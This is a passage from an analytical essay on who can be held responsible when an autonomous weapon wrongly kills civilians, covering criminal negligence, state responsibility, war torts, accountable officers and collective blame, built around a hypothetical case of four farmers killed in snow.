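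A second convoy would be a different case, because if the force had learned what happened to the four farmers and sent the same weapon out in snow again, its commanders could hardly plead ignorance. It is less clear who else would have had fair warning. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) asks whether one robot's unlawful act puts commanders on notice about that robot only or about every robot of the same model. If the robots run identical software, the notice seems to cover every robot of that model, provided that someone has told the commanders.

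### Should carelessness be a war crime?

Legislators could close much of the gap by punishing negligence. Geoffrey Corn, an American military lawyer, proposes "procurement responsibility" for officials who buy weapons, if they should have foreseen a failure of the review process. The Procurer would be an obvious candidate for such a charge. There is also a precedent from 1921, when a German court in Leipzig convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence. He had passed on an order to kill wounded prisoners, wrongly believing that his superior had given it.

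Crootof opposes making negligence a war crime. She argues that nearly every commander would become a war criminal, because fatal accidents are so common in war, and that prosecutors would choose whom to charge for political reasons. She also thinks it would be hard to limit the rule to autonomous weapons, because a careless artillery officer can kill just as many people.

These objections are good ones against an international crime but weaker against domestic prosecution. As Crootof notes, many states already punish people who negligently cause a death. A military court could try the Procurer under such a law without calling the Procurer a war criminal. There would still be deaths for which no individual was negligent enough to be convicted.

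### Heller and Bo

Heller accepts that some wrongful attacks by autonomous weapons will leave nobody criminally responsible. He denies that this is a reason to ban the weapons, because soldiers' honest mistakes leave the same gap. A bombardier, for example, isn't a criminal if the wind carries his bombs into a village. Heller thinks the important question is whether autonomous weapons will make such errors more often than soldiers do. He also thinks that having many people work on a weapon can make it easier to hold someone accountable, because it raises the chance that at least one of them knew about the danger, and only one person has to be guilty to close the gap.

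Bo replied in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that we can't separate human errors from machine errors so neatly. People label the training data and set the limits, software suggests targets, and other people act on the suggestions. An attack that goes wrong often results from several linked errors. Bo therefore wants accountability to address the errors of the whole sociotechnical system. She quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's description of ordinary air strikes, in which the person estimating casualties blames the commander's pressure, the commander blames the estimate, and everyone feels innocent. She doesn't accept that this pattern is inevitable, but fears that artificial intelligence will make it worse.

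Bo expects that if people mostly supervise machines, prosecutors will increasingly have to charge them with failing to intervene. She also expects that courts will have to ask which risks a person could foresee and understand, because nobody will have intended the particular harm. It may even be unclear who carried out the attack. No one had prosecuted a war crime involving autonomous weapons when she wrote, but she warns that courts could repeat a pattern from aviation, where pilots kept getting the blame after automation had taken over much of the flying.

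Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that we should study how people and machines work together, but replies that some states will use autonomous weapons as direct replacements for soldiers, and that whether software helps or hinders human judgment is an empirical question. Accountability is not among the five topics his rejoinder covers.

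Part of the disagreement is about what makes a gap larger. Suppose soldiers would make 100 wrongful attacks in a war, and no court could punish anyone for 70 of them. Suppose also that using autonomous weapons for the same job would lead to 50 wrongful attacks, 45 of them unpunishable. The number of unpunishable attacks falls from 70 to 45, but their share rises from 70% to 90%. The lower number matters more to people who may be attacked, but a family that has already lost someone has reason to care about the share.

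Some cases could support either side. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022), in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, imagine a pilot who attacks a convoy of refugees because drones flying with him misread their sensor data. Heller would compare him to any soldier who relied on a bad report. Bo would also examine who trained the drones and whether the pilot could have questioned them. Walker-Munro and Assaad argue that liability should depend on the details of how the human and the machine interacted.

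Bo's description fits the farmers' case better, because no individual's state of mind covered all the errors that led to the deaths. But she proposes to change how courts judge individuals, not to put the sociotechnical system itself on trial.

### The state answers for its army

International law holds a collective responsible outside the criminal courts. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible when conduct that the law attributes to it breaks an international obligation. The conduct of its armed forces counts as the state's own, even when soldiers disobey orders. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions applies this to everything members of the armed forces do in a war.

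Attributing soldiers' conduct to their state removes much of the problem of many hands. In 2005 the International Court of Justice held Uganda responsible for killings and other abuses by its troops in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court attributed the conduct of the Ugandan army "as a whole" to Uganda, without first assigning each act to a particular soldier. In 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million, including $225 million for harm to people.

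The 2001 articles contain no general requirement of fault, so whether a breach requires intent or negligence depends on the rule in question. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake about a target breaks the ban on attacking civilians. But the 1977 protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. The farmers' force already had the information it needed, and combining that information would probably have been feasible. If so, the state broke this rule even if each officer had an excuse.

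The state would then owe reparation. It can't restore the dead, but it can pay compensation, admit the wrong and apologize, and it may have to promise that the mistake won't happen again. Reparation is hard to enforce because usually only another state can bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction. Victims who sue in their own courts face state immunity, as Italians suing Germany over crimes from the Second World War did after the court ruled in Germany's favour in 2012.

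### International crimes of states

In 1976 the commission tried to go further by provisionally adopting a draft Article 19 on "international crimes" of states, meaning breaches of obligations that protect the fundamental interests of the whole international community. Its examples included aggression, slavery, genocide and apartheid. Supporters thought it absurd to put genocide in the same category as a broken trade agreement.

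Several governments objected, and critics asked what the label would add. No court could try a state for a crime, the draft contained no criminal procedure, and any real punishment would fall on a population that included the regime's victims. The commission set the idea aside in 1998. The final articles refer instead to serious breaches of fundamental norms. Other states must help end these breaches and must not recognize them as lawful.

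A single mistaken attack on four farmers would not have been a state crime under the old draft, and it probably wouldn't be a serious breach under the new articles, which require a gross or systematic failure. A state that kept sending out a weapon it knew couldn't recognize civilians would come closer to meeting that standard.

### War torts

Crootof thinks the success of international criminal law has led people to call almost every terrible attack a war crime, which wrongly suggests that nothing wrong has happened unless a person is guilty. She proposes a second category, "war torts", for serious violations of the laws of war that the state must answer for. A tort is a civil wrong, such as negligently injuring someone, for which the victim can claim compensation. The same attack could be both a war crime and a war tort.

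Crootof compares autonomous weapons to the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which injured many people without anyone meaning to and led courts to develop modern tort law. Criminal law forbids conduct altogether, while tort law lets useful but dangerous activities continue and makes somebody pay for the harm. She prefers to hold the state liable because it decides which weapons to buy and how to use them, and because it can afford to pay. She also argues for strict liability, under which the farmers' families would have to prove a serious violation but not whose carelessness caused it.

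Whether this would make a force more careful depends on how much it would have to pay for each death. Suppose the retest that the Procurer waived would have cost $500,000. At the $6,000 per death that the United States paid after Kunduz, compensation for the four farmers would total $24,000, and the force would save money by skipping the test unless it expected at least 21 such attacks. At the roughly $249,000 per victim of the Iran Air 655 settlement, a single attack would cost almost $1 million, about twice as much as the test.

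An army may also treat compensation as a fee for killing people. Crootof's scheme needs a court or claims body that states would have to create and obey, and they have shown little interest in international tort law so far. The legal scholar Michael Reisman would go further and compensate civilians even when the attack was lawful, since they shouldn't bear the losses from somebody else's war.

### Weapons companies

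Victims could also try to sue the manufacturer. In *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016), the philosopher Peter Asaro says the American military could sue a supplier over a bad product, but someone the weapon wrongly targeted has "no real legal recourse".

American law gives military contractors two strong defences. In 1988 the Supreme Court held that contractors are not liable for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the company warned the government of any dangers that only the company knew about. In the farmers' case, the Tester's record could therefore help the manufacturer by showing that the government already knew about the fault. The second defence bars suits over the military's combat activities in wartime. In 1992 a federal appeals court used it to reject claims that relatives of people who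 died on Iran Air 655 had brought against the United States and companies that had helped to build the Aegis system.

Executives can still be guilty as individuals if they supply a customer knowing that it will use the goods to commit crimes. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch and his deputy to death for supplying the SS with poison gas, knowing it was for killing people. It acquitted their technician, apparently because he had no power to influence the sales. A company that sells a faulty weapon for lawful use is in a very different position.

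During the negotiations in Rome, France proposed giving the ICC power to try companies, but states didn't agree. The African Union's Malabo Protocol of 2014 would let a planned African court try companies. Under the protocol, a company can know something even when the information "is divided between corporate personnel", which is close to the jury instruction in the Bank of New England case. But the protocol hasn't entered into force, and it excludes states, so a prosecutor could charge a manufacturer but not an air force.

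### Complement or shield?

Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) warns that victims may get no remedy when nobody can identify the perpetrator. State responsibility addresses this problem because families need to prove what the armed force did, not which officer was at fault. *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* defends a similar idea, called imputed accountability, for cases that exceed what individuals can answer for. On this view, collective attribution adds to criminal law without limiting it. The 2001 articles do not affect the responsibility of individuals, nor does the Rome Statute affect that of states.

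Sceptics can accept all this and still worry that state compensation leaves the individuals responsible unaffected. When a state pays, the money comes from taxpayers, and the officer who waived a test may lose nothing. A government may also settle a claim to end an embarrassing investigation. The Vincennes case seems to support this worry, since the United States paid but disciplined nobody. The Nuremberg judges' argument applies here, because a state can change its conduct only if people inside it change theirs, and those people may not care about compensation they don't have to pay themselves.

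But the payment in that case didn't cause the lack of punishment, because the decision not to discipline anyone came eight years before the settlement. After Kunduz, the United States both paid families and imposed penalties. The greater danger is that the state controls the evidence. If it can satisfy the victims by paying, it has less reason to release a report that names the Procurer.

State responsibility can also work against such protection. In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had broken its duties to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica and to punish those responsible, partly because it had failed to hand over General Ratko Mladić for trial. The Geneva Conventions also require states to search for people suspected of the gravest war crimes and bring them to court. But these duties apply only to crimes, so they wouldn't force anyone to put the Procurer on trial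 for carelessness.

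## Does naming one accountable officer solve the problem?

An armed force can name an accountable officer, a person assigned in advance to answer for a weapon system or an operation, without waiting for a court to decide who is responsible. If one of the six people in the farmers' case had held such a post, the families would at least have known whom to ask. Whether this would have been fair to the officer, or kept the farmers alive, depends on what powers and information the officer would have had.

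### The Nimrod and the duty holders

British military aviation adopted one of the most developed schemes of this kind after an accident. On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped onto a very hot pipe. The danger had grown over about twenty years, as engineers added a cooling system that used hot air from the engines and later added equipment for refuelling in flight.

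In his 2009 review of the accident, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that people had missed a good chance to discover the danger when they prepared the Nimrod's safety case, a documented argument that an aircraft is acceptably safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. The Ministry of Defence's project team had someone fairly junior manage the work. QinetiQ, a company the ministry had hired as an independent adviser, supported the result without reading BAE's reports. Most of those involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years.

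Haddon-Cave also blamed years of cuts and reorganizations, which had spread responsibility for airworthiness so thinly that it was hard to say who held it. Yet he criticized ten people by name, along with the ministry and the two companies, so in his account the problem of many hands did not leave a responsibility void.

The ministry set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and introduced a chain of duty holders, which typically runs from the commander of an air station through a more senior commander to the head of the service. Each is personally accountable for the risk to life from the flying under their command, and must keep that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A duty holder who can't do so must stop the flying or refer the matter upwards. Duty holders can delegate tasks, but not the accountability. The power to stop flying is real, at least in peacetime. In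 2014 the RAF grounded the gliders it used to train cadets because it couldn't show that they were airworthy.

The scheme mainly concerns accidents. If a drone's engine fails and it falls on a farm, the matter falls to a duty holder. If the drone flies perfectly but attacks the farm, the fault probably lies in targeting. An accountable officer for autonomous weapons would have to cover both kinds of failure, because the snow fault was a technical defect that appeared only as a targeting mistake.

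### Who answers for what under the newer rules

The British ministry has also created posts for artificial intelligence. In May 2024, all defence organizations were nominating an "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer", according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024). The ministry's rulebook on dependable AI, *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), refers to a Responsible AI Senior Officer, which is probably the same post. UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI* reports that each major organization in the ministry has since appointed one.

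The law firm Burges Salmon describes these officers as "accountable for the implementation of AI ethics and compliance activities in their organisation". They therefore answer for whether an organization follows its procedures, which is different from answering for what a weapon does on a particular day. The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* says that "accountability for military effects can never be delegated to a machine". This rules out blaming the software but doesn't identify which person the farmers' families should approach. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, written after September 2025 still cited the November 2024 version of the rulebook. It is unclear whether the ministry has revised it since.

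The American rules name more officials. The Department of Defense issued its first directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the latest version as of March 2026 dates from January 2023. That version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), divides the work as follows.

| Who | What they must do |
|---|---|
| The under secretaries for policy and for research, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Approve the weapon before formal development |
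| The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Approve it again before fielding, after checking the tests, the training and the legal review |
| The heads of the military departments | Train operators and commanders in the weapon's limitations, and watch for changes that call for new tests |
| Combatant commanders, who run operations | Use the weapon in line with its design, testing and approval |
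| Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates it | Act "with appropriate care" and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement |

The loitering weapon would have needed both approvals. The directive exempts some weapons, such as supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against incoming attacks, but not one that hunts for vehicles unsupervised. A modified weapon needs a new review if it is meant for surroundings substantially different from those already approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

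These are serious checks, and each approval leaves names on file. But four senior officials share the approvals, and none of them is assigned to answer for a particular attack. The directive also says that personnel exercise judgment and care "while remaining responsible for the development, deployment, and use of AI capabilities". This principle doesn't solve the problem of many hands, because it holds everyone responsible.

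The directive may soon change, because on 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no new version appears to be public as of early December. Trump's memo calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Its section on accountability is mostly about surveillance and free speech. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* says the section makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping up with the rules on Americans' privacy and civil liberties.

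### Why a name helps

Admiral Hyman Rickover, who built up the US Navy's nuclear fleet, thought that if you can't point to the responsible person when something goes wrong, nobody was ever really responsible. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, applies this principle to artificial intelligence. If a captain is asleep when his ship collides with another through negligence, the navy still removes him. Filler says navies do this because a captain has to build a crew that acts responsibly without constant supervision. He concludes that when nobody answers for a machine's mistake, the cause is an institution's choice, not the technology.

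A captain who expects to answer for a collision has a strong reason to find out beforehand whether the night watch is competent. Similarly, an officer who had to answer for every launch of the loitering weapon would have had a reason to ask what the tests had found. Naming one accountable officer gives that person a personal interest in the gaps between offices. It also fits Himmelreich's view that commanders control the risk of a mistaken attack even when they don't choose the target.

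### Which procedures leave nobody responsible?

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, provide a mathematical result that seems to favour a single officer. They count a person as responsible for an outcome if, at some point in the process, that person could have prevented it whatever everyone else did. If nobody could, they say there is a responsibility gap, although no machine has to be involved. (Others would call this a void.)

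Suppose three officers vote on a launch without seeing each other's votes. The table compares two voting rules with an arrangement adapted from Naumov and Tao's example of a dean who can pass a decision to a committee.

| Rule | Responsible if the weapon is launched | Responsible if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three must vote yes | Nobody | Nobody |
| All three must vote yes | All three | Nobody |
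| A commander decides or lets the three decide by majority | The commander | The commander |

Under the first rule, two officers can always outvote the third, so no single officer can guarantee either result. Under the second, each officer can block a launch but can't bring one about alone. The commander in the last row is responsible even if the board votes, because the commander could have decided either way before handing the decision to the board.

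Naumov and Tao call a procedure an elected dictatorship if, however events unfold, there is some point at which one person can force a yes and can also force a no. Who that person is may depend on how events unfold. They prove that, for yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

One direction is easy, since a person who could have forced either result could have prevented the actual one. For the other direction, suppose a procedure has no gaps, and consider the first point at which anyone can force a result. If officer A can force a launch there but not a cancellation, nobody else can force a cancellation either, because A could overrule them. A can then keep steering towards a launch, and events can unfold so that nobody ever gains the power to cancel. That launch would be a gap, which contradicts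 the assumption, so A must have been able to force both results.

The theorem supports a single officer less than it seems to, though, because it requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, including the harmless ones. Naumov and Tao's example is the launch of nuclear missiles, which takes an order from the president and two officers turning their keys together. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, since any of them could have prevented it. No one is responsible only when the missiles are not launched. An armed force that worries about wrongful attacks can therefore rely on vetoes. It needs someone who can force either result only if someone must also answer for not firing, for instance when a ship fails to shoot down an incoming missile.

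The result also depends on there being only two options. If the officers could also send a reconnaissance drone first, there might be someone who could block any one of the three options but not force any of them, which would close every gap without a dictator.

Responsibility also depends on knowledge. If Bob must draw one of two straws that he can't tell apart, it would be odd to hold him responsible for the result, even though he could have drawn the other straw. Naumov and Tao therefore add that a responsible person must have known how to prevent the outcome. With this addition, a procedure is still free of gaps if there is always someone who at some point knows how to force either result, but it can also be free of gaps without such a person.

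Even the stricter definition makes the Commander responsible for the farmers' deaths, because the Commander knew that keeping the weapon on the ground was sure to prevent them. But the Commander had no reason to keep it there. The definition identifies who had the power to prevent a harm, which is not enough to establish blame.

### Taking responsibility by saying so

If a fair inquiry finds that nobody was at fault, could an officer still take responsibility simply by declaring it? Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, compares this with consent, where a few words from a patient can make it permissible for a surgeon to cut them open. He discusses Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens's proposal that commanders can and must accept blame and punishment in advance for any harm that autonomous weapons under their command may cause.

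Kiener rejects this proposal. One reason to be wary of it is that a promise can't create the fault that blame requires. If a woman offers to take the blame for a car crash she had no part in, and a court punishes her, the court has punished an innocent person.

Kiener defends the weaker claim that people can make themselves morally answerable for harm an AI system causes, either before or after it happens. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are we heading towards a post responsibility era* (2022) also separates answerability from blameworthiness. Roughly, an answerable person owes others an account of what happened and why, even if they did nothing wrong. On this view, General McKenzie's statement that he was fully responsible for the Kabul strike could have given the family a claim to an explanation from him.

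*AI and Responsibility* (Kiener 2025) defends strict answerability, which doesn't depend on fault. Its central puzzle is a well-known philosophical example in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of him if he shrugged and drove on. The book also argues that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. If so, the farmers' families don't need a volunteer to fill a gap, but naming an officer would still give them someone to approach first.

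However, an accountable officer can explain only what they know. An officer who had never seen the test record could truthfully tell the families only that nobody had mentioned snow.

### Limits signed in advance

To help commanders learn what they will have to answer for, Devitt (2023) suggests in *Meaningful Human Command* that they sign an "advance control directive" for the period when a weapon is out of contact or acts too fast for anyone to follow. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they want if they later become unable to decide.

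The directive would describe the weapon and its weak points, the terrain and weather it can work in, and the missions it may carry out. It would also state the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. Records of the weapon's decisions would allow a review afterwards. Before signing, the commander would practise with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators in simulations, slowed down for fast weapons and sped up for slow ones. Senior commanders would need only a summary of each directive, but would accept ultimate responsibility for the weapon's use.

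The entry on weather could have saved the farmers, because someone would have had to write down whether the weapon works in snow, and the Tester's record had the answer. Devitt also insists that a signature counts only if the signer was properly informed. Just as patients who receive misleading information haven't really consented, a commander given facts selected to suit someone's agenda can't bear moral responsibility for the result.

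Devitt admits that advance care directives have a discouraging record in medicine. They have helped some patients, but much research finds no link between them and the outcomes that matter. Illnesses and wars both develop in ways that nobody discussed beforehand. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be confined to a few functions, and its goals won't change. That helps more with a torpedo sent to disable one ship than with a forty-minute search of farmland, where the surprises come from the surroundings.

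### The crumple zone

The American anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" and set out the idea in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a blamed operator protects an automated system and its makers in the same way. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the valve was shut and cut back the cooling water, and much of the early blame fell on them.

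The safety driver in a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 is an even closer parallel to an accountable officer, because Uber had put her in the car to take over if necessary. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. She was partly at fault, but Uber had also switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and reduced the crew from two people to one.

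In the six military cases discussed above, blame didn't regularly fall on whoever was closest to the machine. But an accountable officer is a crumple zone chosen in advance, so the danger of misplaced blame is greater. Filler describes the same pressure coming from senior leaders, who can plead that they lacked knowledge or control. This concentrates accountability on operators who couldn't intervene in practice.

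The best protection is authority to stop a deployment, including one that a superior wants. British duty holders have this authority over flying. A Responsible AI Senior Officer who could only report that a unit had skipped a procedure would have no authority to stop a launch. The authority must also last long enough to be useful, and the Operator's ten minutes is too short.

An officer who can stop a launch also needs to know when to stop it. For that, the officer needs to be shown the test results, including the bad ones and any waivers, without having to guess that they exist. Judging each launch also takes time and staff. An officer who approved all 1,000 or more targets on the first day of the war against Iran, without sleeping, would have had less than 87 seconds for each, and the signature on each approval would have shown little more than who was on duty.

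### Free acceptance

If Kiener is right that taking responsibility resembles giving consent, an officer has to take it freely. But armed forces assign people to posts, and refusing one can end a career. A conscript ordered to sign for a weapon hasn't taken responsibility for it in Kiener's sense.

One can reply that a ship's captain answers for the ship without a special declaration, because that responsibility comes with a command she chose to accept. That seems fair as long as she knew what the command involved and had the means to carry it out. The accountable officer should therefore be able to decline the post, or give it up, if the test results or the staff don't arrive, because otherwise accepting it would be little more than obeying an order.

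### Relief for everyone else

Naming one accountable officer can make everyone else less careful. The Tester may feel that sending the officer the record is enough, and the Procurer may waive a retest, assuming the officer will object if it matters. In the Nimrod case, an independent adviser gave the project team reassurance that the adviser's work didn't justify.

Naming people can also push them toward approval. Under Hegseth's counter-drone memo, officials must explain refusals, and every barrier to approval must have a designated owner, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Applicants are to notify the secretary's office if a decision takes longer than 30 days. The release mentions no similar requirement to explain approvals. An official under these rules has to answer for delay at once,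 but for a bad approval only if something goes wrong.

The post should therefore add a responsible person without reducing anyone else's responsibility. The officer owes the families an account, and an inquiry can still find the Tester or the Procurer at fault. Written duties help, such as Miller's proposal to make testers and mission planners jointly responsible for passing on known faults. The accountable officer should also have to explain approvals as fully as refusals. None of this requires changing criminal law, since holding the post doesn't by itself make an officer liable for crimes under the rules on command responsibility.

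### Who could have held the post?

None of the six people in the farmers' case met all these conditions.

| Person | Reason to choose them | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Understood the software | Any say over missions |
| Tester | Knew about the snow fault | Power to keep the weapon out of service |
| Procurer | Could insist on a retest | Independence, since the waiver was their own |
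| Analyst | Knew about the tractors | Authority over the weapon or the launch |
| Commander | Could refuse to launch, and knew about the snow | The test record and someone to explain it |
| Operator | Could abort | Knowledge of the fault, and more than ten minutes |

The Operator would have been the worst choice for the accountable officer, but a force looking for someone to blame might well have picked the Operator. The Commander would have needed the fewest changes: a list of known faults, an engineer to consult, few enough missions to think about each one, and the right to turn down the post. With these, the Commander would probably have asked about farm vehicles and waited for the snow to stop.

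But the Commander couldn't have judged whether the weapon was fit for winter service. The force would need a second officer to judge that, one who is independent of the Procurer and answers for the weapon's condition as a duty holder answers for an aircraft's. The Commander and this officer would also need a rule for disagreements. If either can keep the weapon on the ground, both are responsible, by Naumov and Tao's definition, for every launch. Neither could then plead, as the Procurer did, that someone else decided to send the weapon out in snow.

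## Is it fair and useful to blame the organization?

Even with a good accountable officer, an inquiry may conclude that much of the fault for the farmers' deaths lay in how the force was organized. If defenders of group agency are right, the force itself can then be to blame. But a force can't be imprisoned, and any punishment of it will fall on people, including cooks, conscripts and taxpayers who had never heard of the weapon.

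### Innocent members

The Welsh philosopher H. D. Lewis made this objection in *Collective Responsibility* (1948), when many people were blaming the Germans as a nation for the war. He thought it as certain as anything in ethics that nobody can be responsible, in the properly ethical sense, for what someone else does. Jan Narveson defended a similar view in 2002, arguing that only individuals can literally bear responsibility because a group acts only through its members' decisions.

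The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) explains that collective responsibility doesn't associate blame with individuals. Lewis and Narveson object to it for that reason. Individuals still suffer from the blame, even though it may not belong to anyone in particular.

How much innocent people suffer when an organization is punished depends on the penalty. If a court fined the force $10 million and 50 million taxpayers split the bill equally, each would pay 20 cents. That is hardly a serious injustice, but it gives nobody much reason to change anything. Disbanding the squadron that launched the weapon would get more attention, but its mechanics would lose their posts.

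### Blame, sanctions and burdens

Defenders of collective responsibility reply that the objection runs three things together:

- Blame is anger or indignation towards the group, or a change in how we relate to it.
- A sanction is a penalty that requires the group to give something up or behave differently. It may simply change people's duties, so that others owe the group less and the group has a stronger duty to improve.
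- A burden is any harm that somebody suffers as a result of the blame or the sanction.

The defenders imagine a military detachment that has collectively decided to use autonomous cruise missiles. The missiles mistake several civilians for enemy soldiers and kill them. Protesters shout insults at members of the detachment, which distresses some of their families who see it. The defenders say that this distress is a burden but not unfair, because the protesters aimed their anger at the detachment. Bullying the members' children would be unfair, because the children would be the targets.

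They compare the families to a murderer's family. If the murderer was the only earner at home, sending him to prison may leave his children poor, but we don't conclude that courts should stop punishing murderers. So if harm to innocent people rules out collective blame, it should rule out individual blame too.

The comparison with a murderer whose family suffers when he is imprisoned works well when some members are at fault along with the organization, but less well when no individual is at fault, which is when defenders most need collective blame. The murderer would deserve prison even if he had no family. But if the force is guilty and all its members are innocent, everyone who suffers from the punishment is innocent. Defenders can answer that the force suffers too, if it is an agent, because losing money, weapons or independence makes it harder to achieve its aims. That answer is consistent,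 but it means that innocent people bear real losses in order to set back something that can't feel the setback.

Protest is also an awkward example of blaming an organization, because a clerk who hears insults at the gate may not realize that the protesters are addressing her only as a member of the detachment. An official finding against the detachment would express the same blame without making her walk through a crowd.

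The burdens also depend on who pays and for what. Taxpayers already compensate patients injured by public hospitals, and few feel accused. So the fairness objection seems weak against compensation but stronger against punishment.

Australia had a real dispute of this kind. In November 2020 an inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton reported credible information that Australian special forces had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan. It recommended withdrawing a citation shared by the whole task group, more than 3,000 people, and the chief of the defence force agreed. After veterans protested, a new defence minister, Peter Dutton, let the group keep it in April 2021 because he didn't want to punish thousands for what a few had done. In 2024 the government instead cancelled the medals of some officers who had commanded in Afghanistan.

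Dutton's reason was essentially the same as Lewis's. But the citation had honoured everyone in the group for its record, whatever each of them had personally done. If people can gain credit for their group's record, it's hard to see why they can't lose credit for it too. Losing an honour is also a much lighter burden than losing a job.

### Taylor's doubts

Fairness matters less if blaming the force achieves nothing. In *Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Taylor is more doubtful about blaming groups than when he proposed holding the military-industrial complex responsible. He finds that existing philosophical models of collective responsibility are of limited use when AI makes high-stakes decisions. Some don't apply to such cases. Others may apply, but the responsibility they identify isn't enough to remove the harms people associate with nobody being responsible.

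When nobody is held responsible for harm done by an autonomous weapon, victims usually have nobody to demand an answer from, and the people who build or use the weapon usually have less reason to be careful. The public may also pick a scapegoat.

The farmers' case supports much of the first half of this argument. Take four common ways of explaining how a group can be responsible:

1. Bystanders who should have organized. Virginia Held argued in 1970 that strangers on a train can be to blame for not joining forces to stop an attack, if it was obvious what they should do. But they can see the attack and each other. The Tester, the Analyst and the Commander didn't know there was anything to organize against.
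2. People who act together. This covers the search for launchers but not the killing of the farmers.
3. Members who share in a group's successes and failures. This may explain why citizens feel ashamed of their army. But feeling ashamed of something is different from being at fault for it.
4. Group agents. This fits the force, but not the whole chain of companies and offices behind the weapon.

Only the last model gives the families something to blame that was plausibly at fault for the whole failure. This raises Taylor's other doubt, that the problems may remain even if the families blame the force. The Procurer may be no more careful next time, and the public may still want to see an officer punished.

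Wood would say there is less to worry about, since some person will nearly always be responsible for deploying the weapon. Daniel Tigard goes further, according to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. He argues that if neither the machine nor any human is a fit subject of blame, it is a mistake to demand that somebody take it. That may be true, but it answers only people who want someone to resent, and a manufacturer that expects no blame still has less reason to test in snow.

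Whether collective blame makes organizations more careful is partly an empirical question, so a philosophical argument can't settle it.

### What penalties do to companies

Good evidence about armies is scarce, but there is some about companies. Workplace safety is the most useful comparison because injuries at work, like the farmers' deaths, often come from carelessness rather than intent.

| Study | Design | Result |
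|---|---|---|
| Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) | Compared Californian workplaces that regulators had randomly chosen to inspect with similar ones they hadn't | 9.4% fewer injuries after inspection |
| Haviland and colleagues (2012) | Tracked injuries at Pennsylvanian factories with and without inspections, which weren't random | 19–24% fewer injuries a year for two years after an inspection with a penalty, and no effect without one |
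| Johnson (2020) | Compared workplaces with fines just above and just below the level at which the regulator issued a press release | Other workplaces broke fewer safety rules after a press release |

Johnson's study comes closest to testing the effect of blame, because the fines on either side of the cut-off were nearly the same and the main difference was publicity. He estimated that the regulator would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. So publicly blaming an organization can make others more careful, at least when they expect the same treatment.

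There are several reasons not to expect as much from an army. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared trouble with their own workers, but the people an autonomous weapon endangers usually live in another country and can't put the same pressure on the army. A company pays fines out of its own money, while a legislature may replace whatever an army loses. Outside safety inspectors had a legal right to enter and could check injury records, whereas an army often decides for itself whether it has killed civilians. Haviland and colleagues also found no effect at factories with more than 250 employees, and armed forces are far larger.

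These results are evidence against the general claim that organizations ignore penalties, but they don't show how a fine would affect an air force. They suggest that it would be better to start with regular outside checks and publicity.

### What victims can get

For the families, deterring the next attack isn't the only point. They may want an admission, an explanation and help.

| Purpose | Blaming the force | Blaming an individual |
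|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | An official admission that later governments inherit | Personal remorse, though perhaps for only a small part |
| Explanation | Can draw on the files of every office | Can reveal what one person knew and why they acted |
| Repair | Can pay, and can withdraw the weapon | Can rarely pay much |
| Deterrence | Works if the cost reaches people who can change something | More direct, but may lead people to hide mistakes |
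| Reform | Can change procedures | Removes one person, whose successor may use the same forms |

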